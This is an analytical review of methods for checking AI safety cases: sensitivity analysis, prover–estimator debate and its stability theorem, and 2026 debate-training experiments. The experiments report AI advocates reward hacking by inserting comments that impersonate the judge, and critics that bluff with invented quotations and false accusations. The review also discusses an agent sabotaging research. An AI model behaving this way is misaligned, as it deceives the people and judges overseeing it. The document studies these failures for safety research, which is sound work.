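A reviewer who doesn't trust the total confidence in a safety case might still use the numbers to decide where to look. In a sensitivity analysis, she changes her confidence in one part of the argument and sees how much the total changes. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) gives each piece of evidence two numbers, one for confidence in the evidence itself and one for how strongly it would support the claim if it were right.

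They give the example of an algorithm with two pieces of evidence for its correctness. The first is a set of test results, which the engineers are 90% sure of but which would support the claim with a strength of only 17%. The second is a formal proof, which they are 50% sure of and which would settle the matter. If either piece can support the claim without the other, the combined confidence is

1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00),

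or about 58%. Becoming certain of the test results would add less than one percentage point, while becoming certain of the proof would raise the total to 100%. The engineers should obviously get someone to check the proof. Hobbs and colleagues treat the starting figures as rough and pay attention to relative changes, which makes the method less vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's criticisms than one that relies on the total.

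Hobbs and colleagues mainly want to find weaknesses that the tree doesn't show, so they label each piece of evidence with its length, the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and when it was submitted and approved. The work began when engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on results in many branches at once.

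Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an artificial but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 105 nodes. Their program detected that one person had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. It then lowered confidence in everything else she had approved, which included almost all the verification reports, and confidence in the top claim fell by about 68%. The exact figure depends on the numbers they chose, but the example shows how much of a case can depend on one person's care. They concede that an approver could defeat the check by waiting a couple of days and then approving a report without reading it.

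This analysis would do little to locate an obfuscated flaw, because it measures how much it would matter if a leaf were false, and in a conjunctive argument every leaf matters. If a reviewer is 99% confident in each of 100 independent leaves, becoming certain of any one of them raises her confidence in the whole argument from 36.6% to 37.0%, whether or not that leaf is the false one. If her confidence varies a little between leaves, the one she already trusts least ranks first, and a false leaf that looks slightly better than the others would rank last.

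The labels could help if they set the false leaf apart, for example if a different machine had run the tests in region 613. But an AI system might run all 1,024 sets of tests with the same software on the same day. The analysis would then correctly rank the software as the greatest shared weakness, and the reviewer could have it checked. If the software worked perfectly, she would still have no reason to look at region 613 before any other.

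## Prover–estimator debate, a protocol designed against obfuscation

In the database case, the critic knows that one of 1,024 regions is faulty but not which one. A recursive debate would make it pick one region to dispute, and it would almost certainly lose by picking one where the agent is safe. Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, lets the critic state how likely each sub-claim is to be false, so it can rate each region as probably safe while maintaining that one of them is certainly faulty.

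In this protocol, the advocate is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoided obfuscation by making the advocate write out the whole argument. Prover–estimator debate returns to expanding only one branch, but the prover now chooses which one.

### How a debate proceeds

The prover first states whether the top claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces a provisional verdict. If the verdict matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small reward. Each round then has six steps:

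1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q sub-claims. A fixed rule, such as "all of them must be true", determines how they decide the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. It may let each one depend on how the earlier sub-claims came out in step 4.
4. A random draw with each probability settles that sub-claim as true or false. The rule turns the results into a verdict on the claim.
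5. The prover gains points if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's score is the reverse.
6. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judges the current claim directly, and that judgement replaces the random verdict. The human answers no other question.

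The number of points in step 5 is

a × (v − p) × w.

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability, and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The value a is 1 if the prover says "too low", −1 if it says "too high" and 0 if it says "about right". The weight w grows by a fixed factor each round and reaches 1 in the last round.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the prover says this is too low. If the draws for the sub-claims make the claim true, the prover gains 0.7 times the weight, and otherwise it loses 0.3 times the weight. On average, it gains only if the estimator's new probabilities imply that the claim is more than 30% likely. So the estimator can't call a claim doubtful and then call everything that supports it certain without giving the prover an average gain.

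An honest prover uses this to trace a lie down the tree. An estimator that lies about the top claim must either also lie about a sub-claim or contradict its first estimate. If it keeps lying, the human contradicts it in the last round. The growing weights ensure that the prover's gain when this happens outweighs its earlier losses.

### One false sub-claim among ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Nine are true and one is false, but neither side can identify the false one. Under the older rules, a critic that guessed would pick a true sub-claim nine times in ten. The estimator can instead assign a 100% chance that the claim is false and a 10% chance that each sub-claim is false.

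The prover must now pick a sub-claim and say whether 90% is too low or too high. Suppose, for simplicity, that a human judges that sub-claim immediately. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" swaps the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. The same is true for any number q of sub-claims if the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false.

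The estimator also has to avoid contradicting itself. Ten independent sub-claims at 90% would make the whole claim about 35% likely, but the estimator has just said that the whole claim is certainly false. The rules therefore let each probability depend on the earlier draws. The estimator gives the first sub-claim a one in ten chance of being false. If the first comes out true, it gives the second a one in nine chance, and so on. Once a sub-claim comes out false, it declares the rest true. Every set of draws then contains exactly one false sub-claim, and each sub-claim is false 10% of the time overall.

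If the prover splits its chosen sub-claim into ten more and nobody can find the flaw among those either, the estimator's doubt about each new sub-claim falls to 1%. The prover can keep hiding the flaw this way, but it has less to gain each time.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but nobody, including whoever wrote it, can say exactly where they are. A reviewer who gives each part a modest chance of failing is hard to prove wrong.

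The defence fails if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. The prover can then pick a true sub-claim every time, say that 90% is too low and collect 0.1 points without risk. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this, Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. He expects this to hold if the two are the same model or similar ones and the estimator can look at the prover's reasoning or context. It won't hold if the prover is much stronger. A regulator might well have only an older model to check a developer's newest one, and the older model wouldn't meet the condition.

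### How stable an argument has to be

An estimator can also use small doubts against a sound argument. Suppose a claim depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator says that the claim is certainly false and gives each sub-claim a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent. The prover picks a sub-claim, the human confirms that it is true, and the prover gains one hundredth of a point. The estimator is barely penalized for being completely wrong about the claim.

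Stability, written ρ, measures how well an argument resists this. The error in a probability is its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An argument is ρ-stable if the error in the verdict on a claim is never more than ρ times the largest error in the probabilities of its sub-claims, even if all those probabilities are wrong at once. With a lower ρ, the estimator has to misstate the probability of some sub-claim by more to cause the same error in the verdict.

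Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that depends on a collection of studies, two thirds of which are favourable. Suppose there are twelve studies, eight are favourable, and the conclusion holds if more than half are. To call the conclusion certainly false, an estimator has to claim that at least two of the eight favourable studies are unfavourable. Spreading those two errors evenly over the eight still leaves an error of 1/4 for each. The error in the conclusion is four times as large, so ρ is 4.

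They show that the smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity. Each set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the verdict gets a weight of zero or more, and for each sub-claim, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight these limits allow.

The paper doesn't calculate ρ for the kinds of argument found in safety cases, so the calculations that follow don't come from it, though they use only this definition.

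A conjunction of q claims, all true, has ρ = q. Reversing any one claim changes the verdict, so each claim forms a set by itself and can have a weight of 1, for a total of q. The total can't be higher, because every set contains at least one claim and the sets containing any given claim can have a combined weight of at most 1.

If a claim needs at least two of its three sub-claims to be true, and all three are, then only reversing two or more of them changes the verdict. Giving each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2 brings every sub-claim to its limit, for a total of 1.5. No other weights give a higher total, because every set that changes the verdict uses up part of the limit of at least two sub-claims, so ρ = 1.5.

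In general, if an argument needs at least m true sub-claims and t of them are true, then ρ = t / (t − m + 1). This gives the following values:

| What the claim needs | Sub-claims that are true | Reversals that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 of 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| At least 7 of 12 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| At least 7 of 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| At least 7 of 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
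| Any 1 of 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have the same rule, but the second is much less stable because barely enough of its evidence is favourable. An author therefore can't tell how stable an argument is from its diagram alone.

### The error in the 2025 definition

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint relied on a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The old definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its sub-claims (ρ below 1). It applied only to estimators whose probability for each sub-claim was nearly right regardless of the earlier draws.

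An estimator can make errors that occur together. Suppose a claim needs two of three sub-claims, and all three are true. The estimator gives the first a 10% chance of being false, then makes the other two match the first draw. Each sub-claim comes out false 10% of the time, and so does the claim. The claim's error is as large as each sub-claim's, yet the argument would have counted as very stable under the old definition. The new definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows for errors that occur together, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose sub-claims can affect the verdict.

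Barnes wrote that the definition in the 2025 version excluded conjunctive arguments, proofs that need every step to be right, and any other arguments in which errors can accumulate. The corrected version allows these arguments, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows.

### What the corrected theorem guarantees

The theorem is about a prover that answers many questions, each n bits long. Every argument has d levels of splitting, with q sub-claims at each split.

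- **Protocol completeness:** If the argument is ρ-stable throughout and the prover can correctly answer every claim in it, an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Protocol soundness:** For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²) that keeps the prover's average reward below s/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here s is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

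An estimator's size is roughly the number of elementary operations it performs, each of which may include a call to the prover. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The margin η can be any positive number, but a smaller margin requires a larger estimator.

With ρ = 2 and d = 5, for example, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016 points. A prover that is right 70% of the time earns less than 0.011 + η. Training favours the honest prover only if η is well below the difference, about 0.005.

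The protocol is sound even if the argument is unstable and the prover doesn't know whether its own sub-claims are true. A prover that builds an unstable argument out of questions nobody can answer still can't gain from it on average. This improves on recursive debate, in which an obfuscated argument would usually win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model training as a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. They prove that if the conditions for completeness fail on only a small share ε of questions, and the margins are similarly small, a prover playing its best strategy answers less than a 5ε share of the questions incorrectly. To approximate this game in practice, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

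### Little gain for a conjunctive safety case

The database case is purely conjunctive, because its top goal requires the agent to be safe in every region. An author could present it as ten successive splits into halves, which gives q = 2, d = 10 and ρ = 2. Suppose a human could tell whether a region is faulty by looking at it, which is a more generous assumption than in the original example.

Suppose first that the agent is safe everywhere, but the estimator says the case is certainly false and divides its doubt evenly at each split. Its estimates stay consistent down to the last round, where it gives one region a 1 in 1,024 chance of being faulty. The human finds nothing wrong, and the prover gains about 0.001 points.

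If one region is faulty and nobody knows which, the estimator can give the same probabilities. The prover picks a region, the human almost always finds nothing wrong, and the prover again gains about 0.001 points. The prover picks the faulty region in only one of every 1,024 debates, and then it loses almost a whole point. The protocol's scores differ between the two cases exactly as often as a check of one random region would find the fault.

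Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the protocol with recursive debate by the difference between an honest and a dishonest advocate's average reward. If the critic in a recursive debate picks branches at random, it reaches a single flaw once in q^d debates, so the difference is about 1/q^d. In prover–estimator debate, the difference is about 1/ρ^d. For a purely conjunctive case, ρ equals q, so prover–estimator debate does no better than random checking.

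The protocol also requires a lot of computation. For the honest prover's reward to stand out, η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), and the size of the estimator grows with 1/η². In the database case, 1/η² contributes a factor of about four million to that size, for an argument with only 1,024 leaves. The formula is an upper limit that a better proof might lower, but it gives no reason to expect the protocol to save computation.

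The protocol does much better if each claim needs only two of its three sub-claims rather than all three. Six levels of such splits give 729 leaves. An estimator that calls a sound two-of-three argument certainly false must misjudge some leaf by at least 1/1.5^6, or about 9 percentage points. If the argument needed all 729 leaves, the estimator could do this without misjudging any leaf by more than about 0.14 points. The honest prover's potential gain at the leaf is therefore 64 times as large in the two-of-three case.

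Attacking a case is also more stable than defending one. If exactly one claim in a conjunction is false, only reversing that claim would change the verdict, so ρ is 1. An AI system arguing that a safety case is unsound therefore has a stable argument, however long the case is, if it knows which claim is false. With an obfuscated argument, no available system knows this.

Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of telling certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her objection seems right for safety cases, where someone has to decide about the long, sound ones too. The protocol rejects them by default, so a developer with a sound but unstable case would have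 to find a different argument.

Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### Where independent evidence comes from

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a way to make an unstable argument stable, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For every question that a human would have to settle, the prover finds several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. By the formula above, a majority vote has a ρ of at most 2 when every piece of evidence is right, however many pieces there are.

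This moves the risk to the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose three tests indicate that an agent can't escape its sandbox, but all three used the same faulty software. The claim that at least two of the three tests passed is true and stable, but it no longer supports the claim that the sandbox is secure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't check independence and that someone has to establish it by other means. Independence affects safety if a developer relies on voting, whereas stability affects only usefulness.

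It is also unclear how often independent evidence exists. In a discussion of the post, Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

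### Other limits of the guarantee

Each split must have few sub-claims, because the estimator must represent a probability for every combination of true and false answers. For q sub-claims, the factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 when q is two, about 1,500 when it is three and about ten billion when it is ten. An author therefore couldn't put all 1,024 regions under one goal, as the original diagram does. Repeatedly halving the set of regions keeps each split small but adds levels, and the rewards shrink with each level.

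The guarantee also holds only on average. The estimator's probabilities look right to the prover across a whole range of questions, and the prover's average reward tracks how often it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on any particular question. An average guarantee is useful to a developer training an AI system over many debates, but a regulator reviewing one safety case needs to know whether that case is sound, and she can't work out from the theorem how likely that is.

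The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build it. It constructs the estimator by starting with even odds and repeatedly correcting whatever errors the prover could detect. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody can compute for the questions that matter, so the procedure can't be run. Training would have to find an equally good estimator some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train small language models under the protocol, and the training didn't produce the honest behaviour the theory predicts.

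Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol has no cross-examination, so a prover can use a word in different senses in different sub-claims. The prover must give its final evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the branch, but this doesn't settle what the terms in the higher claims mean. If "catastrophic behaviour" covers corrupted backups in the top claim but not in a sub-claim, the argument fails even if every probability is right.

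Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised the problem of biased judges. If people consistently rate reassuring claims as more probable than they are, the prover can write and select sub-claims that exploit this. The estimator then has to disagree with the human in the last round or contradict its own earlier estimates, and it loses points either way. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a big issue, and added that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

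### A safety case that relies on debate

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, shows what a developer would have to establish to base a safety case on this kind of training. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The main fear is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate to give correct answers and has to defend four key claims:

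1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. When both debaters play well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays low while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

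The second claim requires "no obfuscated arguments". Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation that expands every argument and counterargument in the debate tree and shows a simulated human judge every path. It would take far too much compute to run, but they suppose that its answers would mostly be true. The developer then has to show that the trained system gives nearly the same answers. The system won't do so if obfuscated arguments can win, because expanding the whole tree would expose a flaw that a debate along one path misses.

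Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof at this point, and they hoped that prover–estimator debate, then unpublished, would supply one. The preprint appeared the next month with the faulty definition of stability. A reviewer who accepted its main theorem as evidence in 2025 would have approved a safety case containing an error that the preprint's authors hadn't yet noticed. The corrected theorem is still useful, but its guarantee is slightly different.

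The developer must also show that small errors in the probabilities wouldn't change the full computation's answers. This is the stability assumption, and the sketch leaves the box for its evidence blank. Buhl and colleagues argue that instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, since it would return no answer to an unstable question. However, a great many of the questions relevant to an AI research assistant might be unstable. Buhl and colleagues also mention that some truths about research may be known only through experience with many examples and be hard to defend step by step.

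Buhl and colleagues call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques", for reasons well beyond obfuscation. The first key claim requires evidence that the system isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably. The second depends on human judges who don't make systematic mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts to secure. The third and fourth hold only where a few wrong answers can't do much harm, which they doubt will be true of the most dangerous systems.

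The sketch's top level is a conjunction because it needs all four key claims. If all four were true, that split would have ρ = 4, the same as the collection of studies in which two thirds are favourable. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the sketch with separate arguments, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. A developer might then have a decent safety case even if each argument had flaws.

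## Experiments on training authors and critics against each other

Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on debate training producing a system that gives correct answers. Training could instead teach the system to be convincing. In 2026, several teams tested whether an opposing critic prevents this. They used tasks with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, so they could check the judge's verdicts.

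Earlier experiments usually gave each debater a side to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same models earlier in training, but further training made no difference when a model argued unopposed.

### What an advocate learns without a critic

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can fail without an opponent. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered each of a set of grade-school maths problems several times, then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On new problems, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72% before training, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

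The model's wrong answers became more convincing after training. The original, untrained model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it. A panel of other models, one each from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, also accepted more of them. Under a rule that all three had to agree, it accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and 65% of those from after. When Zhou used the panel's verdicts as the reward, the error rates of both the panel and a larger model outside it rose further. Adding reviewers is therefore a weak defence if they all judge an answer by how plausible it looks.

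Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's was an effective defence. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On harder programming problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The defence may therefore not work in safety reviews, because a reviewer who could work out for herself whether a system is safe wouldn't need a long safety case.

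The size of the effect depends partly on the model's accuracy, because a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the model gets wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When models could reason, they got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the judge's pass rate exceeded their true accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs.

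### A critic in competition mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that adding a critic to training helps. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The same model wrote solutions as the advocate and argued against them as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The advocate's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The team used the true answers only to measure the results.

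When the advocate trained with the judge alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

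The unopposed advocate learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The advocate that faced a critic didn't learn to insert such comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

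There were only eight runs: three with the judge alone, four with a critic under slightly different settings, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the higher peak, because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the advocate, so some of the hacking may have been delayed rather than prevented. However, accuracy under debate had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training and didn't fall afterwards.

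Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without a critic, by making the advocate write short numbered steps. Safety cases rely on a similar idea, that small claims are easier to check. But accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions, and the advocate eventually exploited the judge more severely. The researchers suspect that following the format left the advocate less capacity for the mathematics. If so, the result may not apply to a safety case whose author has already finished the analysis.

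In another test, the researchers instructed the advocate to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They describe this as a mild test, since a misleading instruction is probably easier to remove than a learned habit of deception.

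### Critics that learn to bluff

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, so it went from conceding often early in training to rarely conceding by the end. Some of its objections were good, such as pointing out steps that the advocate had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

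Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the advocate of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the advocate reply restored accuracy almost to the standard judge's level, although the advocate also began to use capital letters and accusations.

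The paper contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment, in which Qwen3-30B models debated mathematics problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed solutions improved during training, and their final accuracy was between that achieved by training with the judge alone and by training on the true answers. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when the advocate could no longer reply.

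Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse because the advocate only needs correct solutions to win slightly more often than wrong ones. This can hold even if the judge rejects most of both. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the published curves show a single run of each method and the team worked harder on the prompts for debate than on the baseline prompts. Debate had no clear advantage when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

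In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that a critic that lies still serves its purpose, because a developer would keep only the advocate's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic therefore matters only for its effect on the advocate. This makes sense for training, but a regulator judging a single safety case needs the critic's objections. If the critic objects to almost every safety case, the regulator has to check each objection herself.

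The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that such limits may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which a critic of a long safety case would have to do.

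Even a critic that can identify a wrong solution may fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and another to lead the judge to the right verdict. The first became accurate, but the second improved slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

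### Whether the critic needs training

If a critic is useful because it adapts to the advocate, the two have to learn together. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, critics they didn't train were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different conclusion without training any model.

For each of 28 questions involving programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the resulting debates. The group could then imitate training by selecting the solutions that scored best, or the critiques that lowered the solutions' scores the most.

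On the programming questions, when there was no critic, accuracy fell as the judge's favourite was selected from more solutions. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, so longer debates were harder for the advocate to exploit. On the formal proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal did harm. In all three subjects, selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy. A follow-up suggested that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helps much more than looking for the strongest one.

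The two teams' findings may be compatible. Training can teach an advocate a trick that works on every question, which selection from a fixed set of solutions can't do, and a critic that never changes might be easy to fool. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on a fifth of their problems, because skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. Arcadia Alignment also concedes that its method was too noisy to detect a small benefit from stronger critics.

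A stronger critic helped mainly when it could produce a counterexample. In one programming problem, a marker moves at random around a tree-shaped network, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves the marker needs to visit every point. The advocate's formula was wrong. A weak critic tested it on a centre point with two neighbours, agreed with its result of 6 moves, and left the judge 59% in favour of the program. A stronger critic tested the same network, said the right answer was 4, and reduced the judge's support to zero.

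The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic was right that the program fails on this network, but it also miscalculated the answer. The judge, which had to answer with a single word, missed the critic's error. It might also have accepted a miscalculation stated just as confidently about a correct program.

On another programming question, selecting stronger critiques made accuracy worse. Even in the strongest critique, the critic named a suspicious search method but couldn't give an input on which the program failed. This is close to an obfuscated argument, although the critic did suspect a particular part of the program.

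*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an untrained critic is useful. A strong model wrote a solution, the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was right. A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and gives the macro-F1 scores below, which average how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

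| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
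| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly helps in four of the eight rows when compared with a judge that sees only the solution. Elasky and colleagues mainly compare it with a judge that also hears the advocate defend its solution. That comparison makes debate look better in mathematics, because the defence lowered the judge's score in all three mathematics rows. Those lower scores also suggest that a reviewer may judge a safety case better without its author's commentary. A single critique did about as well as a full debate, so rebuttals added little.

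They suggest that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They call this a hypothesis because the original study had only five pairs of models. Even judges that benefited from debate often seem to have accepted the critic's claims without checking them. On one pair's tasks, with Qwen3.5-122B as debater, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions the critic got wrong were harder.

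A reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader than an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. The study is therefore better evidence about getting a second opinion than about adversarial debate.

### A first test of prover–estimator debate

The critics in these experiments could attack a solution but didn't have to give a probability for each of its parts. Prover–estimator debate requires these probabilities. Guan and Hou tested it on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both the prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final sub-claims.

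The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, with no clear improvement over up to 100 rounds of training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

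Before treating this as a failure of the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published, one has to compare the rewards:

| | Published protocol | Guan and Hou's version |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover says about an estimate | Too low, too high or about right | Nothing; it only picks a sub-claim |
| Prover's reward | Depends on whether the verdict differs from the estimate in the direction it named | Higher for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers |
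| Estimator's reward | The opposite of the prover's | A penalty equal to the squared error of its estimates |
| Where the truth enters | A human judges one claim at the end | The larger models' judgements supply labels for training on sub-claims |

The squared-error penalty is a reasonable substitute in one respect, because it is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest estimates. But it replaces a contest with two separate tasks. The published estimator can win even when neither side can find the flaw. Guan and Hou's estimator instead learns by comparing its estimates with labels, which nobody would have for an obfuscated argument.

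Guan and Hou also had the larger models check each final sub-claim several times and take a majority vote, which they say reflects the protocol's stability requirement. Repeated checks make the verdict on that sub-claim more reliable, but they don't make the argument that depends on it more stable.

Their evidence isn't enough to support their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models. A prover that barely changed can't have learned much about either honesty or deception, and a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Even a prover reward near zero would be ambiguous under the published scoring, since a good estimator is supposed to keep a dishonest prover's reward low. Small models failed to learn a modified version of the game, which is little evidence about whether capable models would learn the published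 one.

### Longer arguments and hidden flaws

All of these experiments used tasks that are short compared with a large safety case. A judge can read a whole solution to a competition problem, and a critic can often show that a program is wrong with a single input. The passages in QuALITY are long, but they are source material for answering a question rather than chains of hundreds of claims that all have to be true.

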